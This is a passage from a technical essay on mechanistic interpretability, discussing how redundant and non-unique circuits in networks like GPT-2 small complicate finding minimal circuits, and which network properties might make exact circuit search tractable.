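| docstring | 10% | fails | fails | unclear |
| copying a repeated sequence | 3% | fails | passes | passes |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges matter significantly.

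A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it is close to the model, since scoring 0.001 lower on every prompt is enough to fail. The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect object circuit's without making either noticeably less faithful. Based on Conmy and colleagues' edge counts, that would leave roughly 130 and 830 edges, respectively.

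The same two circuits were both significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The quasi-minimal explanation predicts surplus edges, but people found these two circuits by hand, so the tests provide little evidence about ACDC itself.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Heuristics may also succeed because many different circuits pass the test. Researchers can count the passing circuits only in very small networks, where a program can try them all.

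In the tiny network described earlier, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first part, which has two layers of 128 neurons, had too many possible circuits to enumerate, so they searched only the last part, which has three layers of three neurons and one output. They found 3,209 circuits there that passed. The whole network must have at least as many, because each of these circuits still passes when combined with the entire first part.

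The number of explanations depends on the network's size and what it has learned. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-interpretation pairs rose from 38 to 910,000. When a network of fixed size learned several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. A frontier model has far more units but has also learned far more tasks. By these trends, the first difference would raise the number of explanations and the second would lower it, so the trends do not show how redundant the model's circuits are.

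Several circuits can tie for the smallest, and testing more inputs may not settle which one to prefer. In a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, one circuit can tolerate noise better while another performs better on inputs far outside the training range.

### Different circuits in GPT-2 small

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2 small, but researchers can search for circuits that differ from those already found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks to select edges and penalized reusing edges from earlier circuits. For the indirect object task, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits share only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for two random sets of these sizes.

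The circuits from 20 such searches had only 11 edges in common. A circuit of just these 11 edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 edges exhaustively, which takes at most 2,048 evaluations, and found a circuit of three edges that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

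This is probably not how GPT-2 small normally finds the name. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of whatever name it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head has no information to distinguish tokens, so it should attend to all of them equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers John's score more. The circuit can therefore produce the right answer based on how often each name appears, although in the full model the same head lowers the correct name's score.

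At this accuracy, an exact search of the entire model would be easy. With all other edges set to zero, information about the prompt can reach the output only along a path of kept edges, so a researcher could rule out every circuit of one or two edges by testing about 600 candidates, which takes a few seconds. An exact algorithm may therefore be able to find the smallest circuit, but that circuit can still be a poor explanation of the model.

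Stricter tests leave less room for such alternatives. Chen and colleagues also ran edge pruning from several random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when the circuits only had to give the right answer, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Circuits with different edges may also perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues concluded this about their 75 circuits for copying a sequence. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where the two rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in both function and structure. Chen and colleagues compared the positions of edges across layers, so their two indirect object circuits could still be versions of one mechanism.

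### When the smallest circuit matters

Redundancy makes it easier to find a circuit but not to prove that it is the smallest. GPT-2 small has about 10^18 sets of 13 heads. If a million of them passed a test, random guessing would find one after about 10^12 tries, which is within the generous budget used earlier. A proof that 13 is the minimum would still have to rule out every set of 12 or fewer heads.

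Many uses of a circuit don't require proof that it is minimal. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can help predict or control a model even if it is not unique. Someone who edits a model can test the edit directly, and a few unnecessary attention heads in the circuit may do little harm.

The smallest circuit is not enough for other purposes, such as removing a dangerous behaviour. That requires a blocking set, because every circuit that can produce the behaviour has to be disabled. If 20 nearly separate circuits can produce it, finding the smallest one does little to help stop the other 19.

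A minimum circuit is most useful for showing that a behaviour needs a circuit of at least a certain size. Such a claim depends on exact search or proof, and the hardness results apply to it most directly.

### Properties that could serve as better parameters

A useful parameter must be small in trained networks and limit the search. Redundancy is one candidate, since the branching search based on blocking sets is faster when redundancy is low. But that search needs a monotone test, and the usual tests for language models are not monotone.

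Another candidate is the number of units that interact. If every unit added a fixed amount to the score, the smallest circuit to reach a target would consist of the units that add the most, and an algorithm could find it by sorting. If p units interact and the rest each add a fixed amount, the algorithm could try all 2^p subsets of the interacting units and, for each subset, add the other units in order of contribution, largest first, until the score reaches the target. With p = 20, this takes about a million evaluations, plus one for each remaining unit. The target has to be a minimum score, because finding a circuit whose score is neither too high nor too low is harder.

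Researchers could start to measure p by removing pairs of units and comparing the damage with the sum of their separate effects. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which would take less than a minute to test at 200 evaluations a second. Testing pairs can miss interactions among larger groups, such as name movers and their backups. Interactions also seem to be strong. Removing any one edge of the three-edge circuit from the full model lowers its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

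Exact search could be faster in sparse networks, where each unit has few connections. Every unit in a minimum circuit has a path to the output, because a unit without one has no effect on the output. An algorithm can therefore build circuits outward from the output, adding only units connected to those it has already chosen. If the network has one output and no unit has more than Δ connections, there are fewer than (2.72Δ)^k circuits of k units to test, whatever the size of the network. The problem is then fixed-parameter tractable in k and Δ together.

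A more careful count gives at most 1.9 billion circuits of 12 units when Δ is 4, which is few enough to search, and about 10^14 when Δ is 10, which is too many. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because the output neuron in the clique network is connected to every edge neuron, so Δ is large there. Δ is also too large for the bound to be useful in an ordinary transformer, where each head is connected to every unit in other layers. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues are more promising, and one of their circuits has 12 units. But many neurons can read from or write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, so some units in these models may still have many connections.

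The work on proofdoors suggests measuring how much information passes from one layer to the next. Early heads affect later layers only through the residual stream, so if two sets of early heads leave the same vectors there, an algorithm can discard the larger set. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so for each combination of vectors it stores, the algorithm must try 2^12 = 4,096 subsets of heads in the next layer. If at most q different combinations could arise after any layer, the search would take about 12 × 4,096 × q runs of a single layer. With q equal to a million, this equals about four billion runs of the whole model on each prompt, which is feasible.

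In practice, two sets of heads will almost never leave exactly the same vectors. The algorithm would have to treat similar vectors as equal, and someone would have to prove that the resulting errors do not change the answer. Simas describes a similar difficulty in deciding which inputs a system can do without. A known decomposition of the system can make the check fast, but finding and validating the decomposition also takes work.

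Adolfi and colleagues did not analyse the number of interacting units, the number of connections per unit or the number of distinct states between layers as parameters, and no published theorem about circuit discovery appears to use any of them. The bounds above follow from standard counting arguments. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these three numbers stays small in a trained language model.
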